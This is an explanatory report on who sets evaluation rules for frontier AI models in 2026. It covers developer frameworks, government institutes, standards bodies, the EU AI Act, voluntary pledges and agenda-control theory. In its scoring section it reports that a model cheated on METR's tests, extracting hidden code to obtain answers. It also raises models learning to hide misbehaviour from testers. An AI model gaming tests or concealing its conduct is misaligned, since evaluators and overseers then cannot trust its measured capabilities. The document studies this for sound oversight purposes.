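# Who sets the rules and standards for shared frontier model evaluation

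## What has to be decided before different companies' models can be tested by the same rules?

Shared frontier model evaluation means testing several companies' frontier models by common rules. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The companies that train them, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, are usually called developers. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its developer can stop it from doing something.

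Some evaluations are sets of questions with an answer key. In others, the model works as an agent, which means it gets a computer, some tools and a goal, and chooses its own steps, sometimes for hours. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, an overview from November 2026, describes two common methods of safety testing. In one, testers send the model harmful requests to see whether it refuses. In the other, called red-teaming, they try to get around its refusals with role-play, misleading instructions and persistence.

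Developers still do much of this testing themselves. A third-party evaluator is an organization outside the developer that tests its models or checks its safety practices. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, wants outside evaluators partly to check whether safety conclusions hold up under a different method, and partly to supply expertise that the developer lacks. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the American advocacy group the Center for Democracy and Technology, adds that outsiders could have fewer conflicts of interest, but that tests that reliably measure what their makers intend are still very hard to build.

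Two developers who test their own models by their own methods produce numbers that nobody can safely compare. To put both models under one rule, somebody has to settle at least these points:

- which models the rule covers
- which dangers testers look for
- how hard they try to draw out a capability
- what access they get
- how they score the results
- who does the testing
- who pays
- what becomes public
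- what follows from a bad result
- who may change any of the above

In late 2026 governments, nonprofit evaluators and the developers themselves each hold some of these decisions.

### Which models and which dangers

Testers have to decide which models count as "frontier", because the term has no natural cutoff. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026) defines frontier models as those with cutting-edge capabilities, which leaves a tester to guess whether the sixth-best model counts. The nonprofit ARC Prize, which runs a well-known series of puzzle tests, uses a revenue threshold for its main leaderboard. A company that sells access to its model must take in more than $10 million a month,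 on the theory that paying customers keep a developer from tuning a model to one test. The rule is sensible, but it also excludes strong models from companies with few customers.

An evaluator's capacity also limits which models get tested. METR, a nonprofit that measures how much work AI agents can do on their own, warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* against reading its list as a complete record of the most capable models. When METR named recent gaps in the list, it had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

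Which dangers to test for is at least as unsettled. Some people favor testing for help with biological weapons, others for hacking or for models that work against their developers, and CDT finds little agreement on which risks matter most or how they would arise. NAAIMES limited its first guide to automated tests, mostly of capability. It left out tests of safeguards, tests of a model's tendencies, and experiments on how much a model helps a person do something harmful, and it mostly refers readers elsewhere for agents. The network acknowledges that automating the grading narrows the tests further, because testers then tend to pick whatever a machine can grade. A model could do well on every test in such a set without anyone having checked whether it deceives its users.

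### Effort and access

A model's first answer rarely shows all that it can do. Better instructions, more time to reason, extra tools or a second attempt can each raise the score. Finding the right combination is called capability elicitation, and NAAIMES describes it as an experiment that needs its own safeguards. Testers first try out a handful of items, then tune their prompts and settings on perhaps 70 to 80 percent of the test. They report results only from the remaining items, which they must not look at while tuning. If they tune and report on the same items, the score partly reflects how they tuned for those items.

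A common rule therefore has to set how much effort testers spend on each model. If one developer's model got two weeks of tuning and another's got an afternoon, the gap in their scores would have little to do with the models. The network says scoring should always be identical, but prompts and settings may differ between models if the aim is to learn the most that each can do. Testers must also decide whether to leave the safeguards on. OpenAI (2026) noted in August that some hacking tests deliberately run with lowered safeguards because they measure underlying capability, not how the public product behaves. Both kinds of measurement are useful, but they should be reported separately.

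A tester's access limits which questions it can investigate. When METR examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it worked through an API, which lets outside programs send requests to a model. METR (2026) reports having the finished model, a version it calls "railfree", the model's raw written reasoning, a setup guide and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. METR found overt misbehavior and was somewhat reassured by how visible it was. But it added that if a later model showed less misbehavior, no traditional pre-release test could show whether the model had improved or had learned to hide it, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

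More than a hundred researchers and heads of organizations asked for such access in September 2026. Their open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), calls for evaluators to work inside the companies with the access of highly privileged employees. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they get some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each assessment needs. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

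### Scoring: from 11 hours to more than 270

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest case of a scoring rule determining the result. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI agent is predicted to complete half the time. METR hires professionals to do most of a set of over a hundred tasks, mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of their successful attempts. The agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits the results with a logistic curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

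With time on a logarithmic scale, such a curve has the form p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b). In this formula, p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, b sets how steeply the curve falls, and h is the horizon, the value of t at which p is one half. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, which the agent usually finishes in much less time.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any public model METR had run on the same basic agent setup. By cheating METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR computed the horizon under three treatments of such attempts:

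| Treatment of a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | not stated |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day. A figure of 270 hours is far beyond anything the model attempted. If failures on the longest tasks are counted as successes, the curve no longer crosses 50% within the range of the data, so the estimate has to be extrapolated. Discarding those attempts removes all the evidence on several long tasks, which is why the upper limit is an absurd 11,400 hours. METR considers its task set unreliable above 16 hours and called none of the three figures robust.

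Sol's ranking also depends on which rule is used. Transformer notes that at 11.3 hours, Sol is about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos; at 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both. If a law imposed extra duties for models with a horizon of 24 hours or more, Sol would be exempt under METR's usual rule but covered under either alternative.

There are arguments for more than one treatment. An agent that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the task, but it has shown some hacking skill, which a tester worried about that risk might want to count. METR still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this conclusion on the general trend in capabilities and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

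These measurements are coarse even without cheating. METR (2026) said in January that the error had historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10 or 20 percent above the previous best. The method is not precise enough to support a threshold written to the nearest hour.

### The harness: 62.7 percent or 99.9

The second case concerns the harness, the software that passes the test to the model, sends the model's actions back, and controls what the model can remember from one step to the next. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions. Players have to work out the aim and the rules by trying things, and the score compares the number of actions a model uses with a human baseline.

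In July 2026 OpenAI objected to the official harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn from only its past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which keeps a running summary of older material instead of dropping it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

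By September ARC Prize was reporting results under both conditions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's next flagship scored at best 62.7 percent with the Standard harness, a minimal interface that is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model writes. Its best score was 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness, which turns on memory features OpenAI built for its own model. The two best runs used different reasoning settings, but this does not explain the gap. With reasoning effort at "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent on the Provider Adapter, well above its best Standard score.

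Which number is right depends on what one wants to know. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as an equal comparison between companies, and believes a truly general AI should succeed under it. OpenAI argues that people use its models with the memory features on, so a test without them measures a product nobody uses. ARC Prize had an older argument for excluding custom harnesses. In a trial reported by The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a familiar game with a hand-built harness and zero on an unfamiliar one. That result is a reason to exclude harnesses built for particular games, but it is little evidence against general memory features, and on that narrower point OpenAI seems to have the better case.

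News reports soon mixed up the two conditions, comparing the 99.9 percent cited in OpenAI's launch post with Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage did the same. The like-for-like gain, from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, is still very large. ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels, which works well for a leaderboard, but a rule that attaches a duty to a score has to choose which result counts.

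### Money, publication and consequences

Someone has to pay the evaluators, and the developers have most of the money. The AI Evaluator Forum letter does not rule out payment by developers. It asks that frontier companies not own or govern evaluators or have other significant business with them, that payment not depend on the findings, and that funding continue after an unfavorable report. ARC Prize accepts donations from AI companies, discloses them, and says they give donors no influence over what it tests or when it publishes.

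A developer can still control what an evaluator publishes after testing ends. METR did its June evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that drew on non-public information, so the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Apollo's November terms, which thezvi quotes, restrict OpenAI more. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable.

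Some secrecy is in everyone's interest. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that the Canadian institute in the ten-member network argues for openness about methods but would withhold dangerous biological or hacking material and the details of successful attacks on safeguards. Publishing questions can also spoil a test, since later models may train on them.

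What to do about a bad result is the decision that technical documents most readily leave to others. NAAIMES excludes the interpretation of results from its guide. METR compared Sol with a threshold that OpenAI had written, and OpenAI's framework also governs what happens when a model crosses it.

The power to amend the rules is used more often here than in most fields, because a test no longer separates the leading models once they all score near the top. ARC Prize releases a new version of its test roughly every year and may change its selection criteria at any time, with input from its board and an academic panel. Practice can also depart from the written rules. ARC Prize's policy caps a run at $10,000, but its table lists Astra's best Standard run at $26,098, and neither explains the difference. In mid-2026, the field as a whole had no settled rules to amend. *Evaluation Cards* (2026)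 was still surveying experts through a Delphi study, which uses repeated rounds of questions, to find out which evaluation standards had a consensus behind them.

### Benchmark, standard, audit, license

People often use these four words interchangeably, though they involve quite different amounts of power. A benchmark, such as ARC-AGI-3, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. It produces a score but doesn't require anyone to do anything. An evaluation standard is an agreed rule on which models to test, how, by whom, and what a result means. It may name a benchmark, or it may cover only the conditions of testing, as does AEF-1, the example given in the AI Evaluator Forum letter.

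In an audit, an outsider checks a developer's claims or practices against evidence, ideally using a standard that someone else wrote. Apollo's work at OpenAI comes close to this. Apollo will assess four claims, including that models have not tried to subvert their developer's intentions during internal use. A license is permission that a developer must get from an authority before training or releasing a model. A failed test stops a release by itself only when a license is required. The other three can stop a release only if a law, a contract or the developer's own promise backs them.

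### Why have a common rule at all

One reason for shared rules is that a customer, a minister or a rival developer who reads that one model is safer than another needs to know that both were tested the same way. AISI expects shared methods to make evaluations more comparable and to strengthen the science behind them. Different organizations can still do the testing. The AI Evaluator Forum letter asks for several evaluation organizations in each company and for openness about where they disagree, since one common method can be wrong about every model at once.

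The other reason is fear of losing ground to competitors. Careful testing takes time (a METR time-horizon evaluation alone needs at least a week or two), and it may reveal a problem that should delay a release. A developer that waits could lose customers and investors to one that didn't test. Each developer might be glad to test thoroughly if all the others did, but reluctant to be the only one. A common rule is supposed to remove the disadvantage of testing first. The argument probably overstates this disadvantage a little, because test results also help sell models to cautious buyers, but it gets stronger as the likely delay grows from days to months.

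It also works only if the rule covers the careless developer. In November 2026 Canada, France and four other countries, together with ten companies including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed a declaration that promises common technical standards and some independent testing. Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China had not signed, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* found it unclear how anyone would enforce the declaration.

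## Who writes evaluation rules today, and what force do they have?

Like many other evaluation rules, the November declaration, titled the Paris call for AI safety and security, has no enforcer. As of late November 2026, developers write most of the rules that determine what happens to their own models. Government institutes test models when developers let them, and standards bodies publish documents that companies are mostly free to ignore. The main exception is the European Commission, which since August 2, 2026 has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model on the EU market and fine a developer that refuses. In the United States, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, the administration has largely favored voluntary safeguards, and several bipartisan bills that would require audits or pre-release evaluations have not yet become law.

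In the table below, CAISSI is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the US Commerce Department center that tests frontier models. It was called CAISI until this autumn. ISO and the IEC are worldwide standards organizations whose members are national standards bodies, and CEN and CENELEC are their European counterparts. MLCommons is a nonprofit consortium of companies and academics that builds benchmarks.

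| Source of rules | Who writes the text | Who approves it | Whom it binds | What happens on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety framework | The developer | The developer | The developer, by its own promise | Mostly damage to its reputation |
| CAISSI | Its staff | Commerce Department | Nobody | No legal penalty |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Its staff | UK government | Nobody | No legal penalty |
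| International network (NAAIMES) | Members' technical staff | The ten members, by consensus | Nobody | Nothing |
| ISO/IEC | Experts from national standards bodies | National bodies, by vote | Nobody, unless a law or contract cites the standard | Loss of a certificate or a contract |
| CEN-CENELEC | Experts from European national bodies, partly at the Commission's request | National bodies, by vote; the Commission decides whether to cite the result | Nobody directly | The company must prove compliance with EU law some other way |
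| MLCommons | Working groups of members and outside experts | The consortium | Nobody | Nothing |
| European Commission, under the AI Act | EU legislators wrote the Act; the Commission adds guidelines and can change thresholds | EU legislators; the Commission for its own additions | Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU | Fines, and possibly removal of the model from the market |

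### The developers' own frameworks

A safety framework is a document in which a developer describes the dangerous capabilities it tests for, the results that would worry it, and how it would respond. Anthropic released its version, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and calls it the first of its kind. The practice spread after the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul. According to the Brussels think tank CFG, 16 developers of advanced AI voluntarily agreed there to publish risk assessments and safety frameworks before the next summit.

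Governments also agreed at Seoul to identify the thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe without suitable safeguards. Transformer's *Leaked* reported that the draft statement for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, built on none of the promises from earlier summits. Meanwhile, the companies had been writing their own thresholds, such as the OpenAI one that METR applied to GPT-5.6 Sol.

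The developer also picks the tests, interprets the results and can rewrite the framework. A California law in force since January 2026 makes large developers publish their frameworks, so outsiders can at least notice when one changes, but it lets the companies set the thresholds.

### CAISSI

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the center to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry develop voluntary standards, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). That mandate lets the center advise and assist but doesn't give it the power to order a test.

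In practice the center tests models under agreements with developers. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, but not Meta, as companies whose unreleased models the center's scientists examine. The arrangement predates the current administration. In early 2025 OpenAI reported that its agreements with the American and British institutes had led to evaluations of o1-preview and o1.

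A company's agreement with a government may not be entirely voluntary when the government has other ways to hurt the company. In June 2026 the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export restrictions affecting Anthropic, after a dispute involving the company's models and the Pentagon. The dispute was not about CAISI's tests, but a developer that has seen this happen has some reason to stay on good terms with the department's testers, even if no law requires it to give them access.

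The center itself is struggling, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (November 8, 2026). It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, July 2026). Arvind Raman, who runs the parent institute, has also been the center's acting director since then. The center has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

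Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Both spoke anonymously, so the claim deserves some caution. Critics fear that political appointees or the industry's friends could alter or mute the center's findings, while others think being closer to the president might bring it more attention and money. The center's lack of publications is easier to verify and may matter more for standard-setting, because other evaluators can't adopt or criticize methods they never see.

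It is also unclear who in Washington would take over. On October 4 Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" ("super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI). The Force is supposed to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organizations and others, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes that it has no statutory authority. One of its members, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which has enforcement powers over unfair business practices and competition, but these don't extend to writing a test for biological weapons knowledge.

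### AISI and the international network

The UK's AI Security Institute also tests by agreement and has no legal power to compel a developer. The Associated Press comparison puts the institute's budget at roughly $80 million a year, which buys staff and computing time that CAISSI cannot match. At the Paris meeting in November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed that the institute's experts work on the common effort, and he wants AI to be prominent when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

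Both institutes belong to NAAIMES, which started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It works by finding what its members already agree on. In December 2025, CAISI hosted the members in San Diego, along with companies and technical organizations. A list of agreed practices and open questions came out on February 13, 2026, and the full guide to automated testing came out in July.

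American drafts had a large part in this. NIST said the early consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including its draft on automated benchmark evaluations, and that CAISI would keep advocating for US interests in the network. AISI describes the July guide as building on NIST AI 800-2. None of this is improper, since someone has to write a first draft and the other members could object. A body without legal power can shape a rule this way, because a small evaluator with no method of its own will probably copy the one that ten governments have endorsed. The network's next subject is AI agents. CAISI has no permanent head or recent publications, so it seems less likely to supply the first draft this time.

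### Standards bodies and MLCommons

A joint committee of ISO and the IEC writes international standards on AI. National standards bodies send experts, many of whom work for companies, to draft a text, and the national bodies then vote on it. Companies follow the result voluntarily unless a law or a customer's contract requires it. The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 from 2023, sets out how an organization should manage AI, including who is responsible, how it assesses risks, and how it reviews its own performance. An auditor can use it to check that a company has a process for managing AI, but certification doesn't require testing a model for dangerous capabilities, so it is of little use for comparing two frontier models.

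CEN and CENELEC have a route to legal force that ISO and the IEC lack. The Commission can ask them for a standard that spells out a duty in EU law. If the Commission accepts the standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, and a company that follows the standard is then presumed to have met the duty. A company may choose another method but has to show that it meets the duty. This route has mattered little for frontier evaluation so far, because the Commission's original request on AI concerned "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses credit, rather than general-purpose models.

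MLCommons comes closer to testing different models by the same rules. Its founders in 2020 included Google, Intel, Meta (then Facebook) and Nvidia. In December 2024 it launched AILuminate, a safety benchmark that sends a chatbot thousands of prompts in twelve categories of harm and grades how often the replies break the benchmark's rules. MLCommons keeps half of the prompts secret so that developers cannot tune their systems to them. A system earns the middle grade, "Good", when it produces about as many bad replies as a reference set of openly available models. The grade therefore depends on how other developers' models perform and does not establish how many bad replies are acceptable. The original version also scored only single replies, which is of little help in evaluating an agent that works for hours.

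### The European Commission

The EU's AI Act, which the European Parliament and the member states adopted in 2024, has the strongest rules on the list. A general-purpose model counts as carrying "systemic risk" by default if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A developer can contest that label, and the Commission can apply it to smaller models or change the threshold. The developer of such a model must evaluate it with standardized, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, including adversarial testing, or red-teaming. It must also reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. These duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

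The Commission can start by asking for documents. If the documents don't show whether the developer complies, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can ask for access to the model through an API or other technical means, including access to the source code. It can then tell the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or take it off the EU market. A developer that fails to meet its duties or refuses access can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

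METR could not have insisted on any of this when it tested Sol. A developer must notify the Commission when a model reaches the threshold, but it can release the model without waiting for anyone's approval. It can also keep a model out of the EU, though it would lose access to a large market.

The Act also requires standardized protocols but contains none. Until European standards for these duties exist, developers can show compliance by following a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from developers and others. The law does not specify how to count a cheating attempt or which harness to use. The Commission will have to work out its position on such questions case by case, and it has had little time to do so because enforcement began less than four months ago.

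### Two pledges in one autumn

Public alarm about rogue agents produced two voluntary agreements within six weeks. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names the companies on the White House Accord, and Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) gives the list for the Paris agreement as of November 10.

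| | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Paris call for AI safety and security |
|---|---|---|
| Date | September 29, 2026 | November 9, 2026 |
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia |
| Governments | United States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway |
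| Civil-society groups | None | AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero, SaferAI |
| Notable absentees | Microsoft, AMD and Palantir, whose chiefs attended the meeting | United States, China, United Kingdom, Japan; Google, Meta, xAI |
| Outside testing | An external auditor or evaluator checks the company's controls | Developers make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate their models |
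| Who writes common standards | The companies, in regular meetings | Governments, developers and researchers together |

Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies on both lists.

In the one-page Accord, each company promises internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside assessor and a board committee that receives everyone's reports. According to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the outside assessor's job is to assess whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", which is narrower than testing the model. If a developer builds a monitor to catch only crude hacking attempts, an auditor could truthfully report that it works as intended, even though the model might still be able to hack a hospital by subtler means. The Accord also doesn't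 create a government-appointed auditor or pick a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so the companies choose both the auditor and the method.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but his administration has not said how it will monitor whether the companies comply. The most consequential line may be the one saying that it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology evolves. If Congress did so, it would start from practices the six companies worked out among themselves.

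The Paris call goes further on the tests. Its signatories promise a common framework for evaluating models, with special attention to cyberattacks, to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and to loss of control over AI systems. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in standard formats and collect them in a public repository, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). That repository, if it appears, would partly make up for CAISSI's silence. The French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions.

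The framework is supposed to build on NAAIMES, so its signatories have in effect given work to a network whose members mostly have not endorsed their plan. Of the six governments that signed, only Canada and France have their own seats in the network. Finland and the Netherlands take part through the EU, and Bahrain and Norway are not members. The United States, the United Kingdom and Japan are members but did not sign, although all three had senior representatives at the Paris meeting. At that meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer exchanges on risk assessment and stressed that states could take different approaches to overseeing models. The members that have not endorsed the plan may cooperate anyway, since they already share methods, but they are not obliged to.

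Governments had asked for more when they were not negotiating with companies. On September 21 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a statement endorsed by 22 political leaders, including Canada's Mark Carney and the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. It calls for mandatory testing before deployment and asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and verify compliance. The statement did not create that institution (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026), and the United States, China, Britain and France did not endorse it. In November, when ten companies were among the signatories, the promise on testing was only to help independent experts evaluate models.

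### Decisions that no public body makes

The Associated Press contrasts frontier model evaluation with American car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars with dummies inside, measures the damage, publishes the data and sets national standards. No public body does all of that for frontier models, and for some of the decisions, no public body is responsible.

The most important of these is how much dangerous capability is too much. The EU's threshold measures the computing power used in training, which determines when duties begin but not which test result should stop a release. More than two years after Seoul, the leaders who signed the September statement wanted governments to convene when models cross "capability thresholds", but left those thresholds for later negotiations to define. Until someone defines them, the working definitions of an unacceptable result are those in the developers'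 frameworks.

At least in the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, developers also do not need anyone's permission or a passing test result to release a model. Governments there can pressure a company before a release or react afterwards. China's internet regulator requires many public chatbot services to pass a security assessment and register before launch, but its rules grew largely out of concern about content. Where no approval is required, testing is weaker too. In a paper for the international network, France's evaluation institute advises evaluators with limited resources to establish first which decision a test will inform and which results would change the next step. Government testers who follow this advice today will often find that the developer makes that decision.

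The rules leave more unsettled about procedure than about anything else, though this may not be the most important gap. Evaluators rely on advice or their own habits to decide how long to spend drawing out a capability, whether to switch on a developer's memory features, and what to do with cheating attempts. Even advice is scarce for testing agents. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world, even for something as simple as booking a flight. Older methods check only whether the agent booked the right flight, so they can miss a serious mistake made along the way.

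## How does control of the agenda decide what a standard says?

A committee deciding how long testers may work on a model, or what to do with cheating attempts, can vote only on the texts that reach it. Agenda control is power over which proposals come to a vote, in what form and in what order. It includes gatekeeping, the power to keep a proposal from reaching a vote, and proposal power, the power to write a text that the others can only accept or reject. Political scientists and economists developed the theory mostly for legislatures and local budgets, but the same reasoning applies to a technical committee.

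### If anyone can propose anything

The Scottish economist Duncan Black provided the benchmark in 1948. He considered a committee with an odd number of members who choose a point on a single scale. Each member has a favorite point and likes proposals less the further they are from it on either side, a pattern economists call single-peaked preferences. Black put every motion to a vote against every other. As Vlek restates the theorem in *Duncan Black*, the winner is the motion that the median member, the voter with half of the others on each side, likes best.

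Suppose that five members of a standards committee must choose how many days of outside testing a frontier model needs before release. A developer wants 10 days, a cloud company 20, a government institute 30, an insurer 45 and an outside evaluator 60. The institute is the median member, and 30 days beats any other number in a majority vote. Against 20, it gets the votes of the institute, the insurer and the evaluator. Against 45, it gets the votes of the institute, the cloud company and the developer.

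Black's result requires a single scale, single-peaked preferences, honest voting and a chance for every motion to be put to a vote. Black wrote, "We do not inquire into the genesis of the motions" (quoted in the forum post *Original median voter theorem paper, Duncan Black in 1948*). That was reasonable for his proof, but in a working group where one member drafts the text, the origin of the motions may decide the outcome.

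### Take it or leave it

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, asked what happens when only one party can make a proposal. They had local budgets in mind, such as when a school superintendent proposes a budget and the residents vote yes or no. If they vote no, the schools get an amount fixed by law, which may be last year's budget or nothing at all. The median voter cannot hold out for a better offer, because nobody else can make one. In the model, there is a single vote, everyone takes part, and voters decide independently. The proposer knows exactly what everyone wants, and wants to spend as much as possible.

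The same reasoning applies to the testing committee, where a drafter may want either more or less than the median member. We assume that each member judges a proposal only by how many days it is from their favorite, and that ties pass. The status quo is the rule that stays in force if no proposal passes. If the status quo is zero days, the institute, whose favorite is 30 days, accepts anything from 0 to 60, since 0 and 60 are equally far from 30.

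If the developer writes the only proposal, it asks for 10 days and gets them. The institute would prefer 30, but it would rather have 10 than nothing. If the evaluator writes the only proposal, it asks for 60 days and wins by three votes to two. If all members can amend freely, they settle on 30.

Now suppose that a 20-day rule is already in force and the institute accepts only periods of 20 to 40 days. If the developer controls the agenda, it blocks any proposal and keeps the period at 20 days, because a longer period is worse for it and the institute would reject a shorter one. If the evaluator controls the agenda, it can propose 40 days and get it.

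In general, if m is the median member's favorite and q is the status quo, the acceptable range runs between q and 2m − q. The drafter picks the point in that range nearest to its own favorite.

| Status quo (days) | Range the institute accepts | Developer drafts | Evaluator drafts | Free amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 60 | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| 10 | 10 to 50 | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| 20 | 20 to 40 | 20 | 40 | 30 |
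| 30 | 30 only | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 40 | 20 to 40 | 20 | 40 | 30 |

A drafter's power therefore depends on how bad the status quo is for the median member. With no rule in force, the choice of drafter makes a difference of 50 days. With a 20-day rule it makes a difference of 20 days, and with a 30-day rule it makes none. Even an unpopular interim rule can be worth having just because it limits what the next drafter can get passed.

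Romer and Rosenthal similarly argued that most voters may be better off if officials can impose some tax without asking them. If rejecting a budget leaves schools with no money, officials can get a very large budget approved by threatening to close the schools. For the same reason, they were wary of "zero-base" budgeting, in which a program's funding lapses unless legislators renew it. A standard that expires on a fixed date creates the same problem, because members who reject the new edition are left with no standard and so must accept more or less what its drafter offers. They could refuse if the old edition stayed in force.

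The status quo in the testing example is what would happen without the rule. Some developers already invite outside testers, so the true figure for them is more than zero. The median member is not always the decisive voter. In Romer and Rosenthal's case of three voters and a worn-out bridge, the decisive voter changes several times as the old bridge gets better. The testing example avoids this by assuming that everyone dislikes ten days too many as much as ten days too few.

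### Keeping the gate shut

When the developer keeps the 20-day rule by proposing nothing, it is gatekeeping. *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power* (Shepsle and Weingast, 1987) studies this power in committees of the US Congress. In its model, members have favorite positions on several issues at once and decide by majority. Only the committee can make the first proposal on its subject, but the other members may then amend it.

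Shepsle and Weingast found that gatekeeping by itself is only a defensive tool. If the developer opened the 20-day rule just to correct some wording, another member could move to change 20 to 30, and the amendment would pass. Shepsle and Weingast call this getting "rolled". A gatekeeper who fears being rolled will leave even a badly written rule alone, which may explain some of the obsolete text in old standards.

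A drafting committee has much more influence if the final text also needs its approval. Suppose the committee proposes 30 days of testing with confidential results. A majority of members would like to add full publication, but the committee would rather have no rule than one that requires publication. If the committee can withdraw the text at the end, there would be no rule if the amendment passed. Members who want publication but care more about testing then have a reason to vote against the amendment. An observer might mistake their votes for deference to the committee's expertise.

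The threat to withdraw the text must be credible. The drafting group would not withdraw it over a short public summary if it still preferred the amended rule to no rule. Members must also expect the withdrawal and be free to vote accordingly, which is difficult for a member who has publicly promised to support publication.

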